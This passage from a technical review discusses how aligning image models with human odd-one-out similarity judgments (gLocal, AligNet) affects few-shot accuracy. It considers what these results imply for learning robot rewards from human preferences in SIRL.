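| Accuracy with five examples per category | 67.7% | 47.6% | 69.9% |
| Score for detecting images of an unfamiliar category | 90.2% | 92.8% | 95.2% |

The naive and gLocal transformations match people's similarity judgments equally well, but the naive one lowers five-example accuracy by 20 percentage points, while gLocal raises it by 2. For two other CLIP models, the naive transformation lowered accuracy by 12 and 20 points, and gLocal raised it by 2 and 1. A representation can therefore agree better with people's similarity judgments and be much worse for other tasks.

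The cause seems to be the questions. The random triplets in THINGS mostly reveal broad categories, such as whether something is an animal or a tool. The answers rarely depend on the difference between two breeds of dog, so the naive transformation could discard that difference. Only 12% of images kept the same nearest neighbor after the naive transformation, compared with 76% after gLocal.

The gains from gLocal were also largest where broad categories mattered. On a task with 13 broad categories, where the test images came from subcategories absent from training, accuracy rose from 65.3% to 71.9%. On textures it rose only from 62.8% to 63.3%, and for two of the other CLIP models it fell by about a percentage point. Networks trained only to classify ImageNet gained on the broad-category tasks but hardly at all on the others. As a control, the team replaced people's answers with deliberately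 wrong ones, which either left the representation unchanged or made performance substantially worse. So the benefit probably came from people's answers and not from the extra training alone.

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, scaled this up with a method called AligNet. (The journal version appeared in 2025.)

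1. They adjusted a large image model, the teacher, to predict people's THINGS answers, including how uncertain people were. It matched 61.7% of held-out answers, close to the estimated maximum of 66.7%.
2. They sorted ImageNet photographs into clusters using the teacher's representation, then formed triplets with two images from one cluster and one from another.
3. The teacher estimated how likely each pair was to be the most similar.
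4. They trained other image models to reproduce these probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights.

To test the result, the team collected new odd-one-out answers from 473 people. Before training, the models matched the majority answer 36% to 57% of the time on triplets from very different categories. After training, they matched it 66% to 69% of the time, more often than one person matched the majority of the others (62%). Their uncertainty also became more like people's, as they were less sure about the triplets that people took longer to answer. On triplets from within a single category the gains were smaller, and one model that already did well there didn't improve.

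With one labeled example per category, transfer accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. It also rose on every test with unfamiliar subcategories, and by up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs that most image models misclassify.

Some of this gain may come from the teacher's general knowledge of images. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared AligNet with a version without the human alignment, and where the two disagreed, every participant agreed with AligNet more often. This shows that the human answers changed what the model treats as similar, but agreement with people doesn't measure accuracy on new tasks.

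### From photographs to behavior

These studies support the basic idea behind SIRL. For a robot, the equivalent of learning a category from one example would be learning a new person's reward from a few preference queries. SIRL's results with held-out people are consistent with these studies, though on a far smaller scale.

The vision tasks were well suited to the method because people's judgments about objects mostly follow categories such as "animal", and many of the tests used similar categories. Rewards often depend on differences that these categories don't capture. A full mug and an empty one are both mugs, but the difference matters near a laptop. A photograph of a single object also doesn't show speed, the order of events or the distance between two moving things. Sucholutsky and Griffiths' results for digits suggest that the method helps less as the task becomes less similar to the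 images people judged, and robot trajectories are less similar to those images than digits are.

Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their models ignore the context of a similarity judgment, as well as differences between individuals and cultures. This limitation matters for a robot because context can change which movements people group together. Sucholutsky and Griffiths argue that representing the world in the same way is a precursor to expressing shared values, but their experiments measure image classification. A model could organize objects exactly as people do and still learn the wrong preference about them.

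The most important difference may be that policy optimization searches for behavior that the reward overrates, while a set of test photographs stays the same whatever the classifier gets wrong. The closest test uses photographs that researchers selected because they fool most models, but nobody searched for new ones that would fool the aligned models. Better accuracy on these photographs is encouraging, but it doesn't replace testing a reward by training a policy on it.

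The naive transformation's failure seems more likely to carry over to robots than the size of the gains. SIRL's frozen representation could likewise lack a feature that rarely affected people's answers. A designer could add a penalty like gLocal's to preserve what a pretrained network distinguishes, but this would also preserve spurious features. It would make sense to probe the new representation before freezing it for features that seldom varied in the questions, and to check that it predicts preferences at least as well as the old one on tasks that depend on those features.
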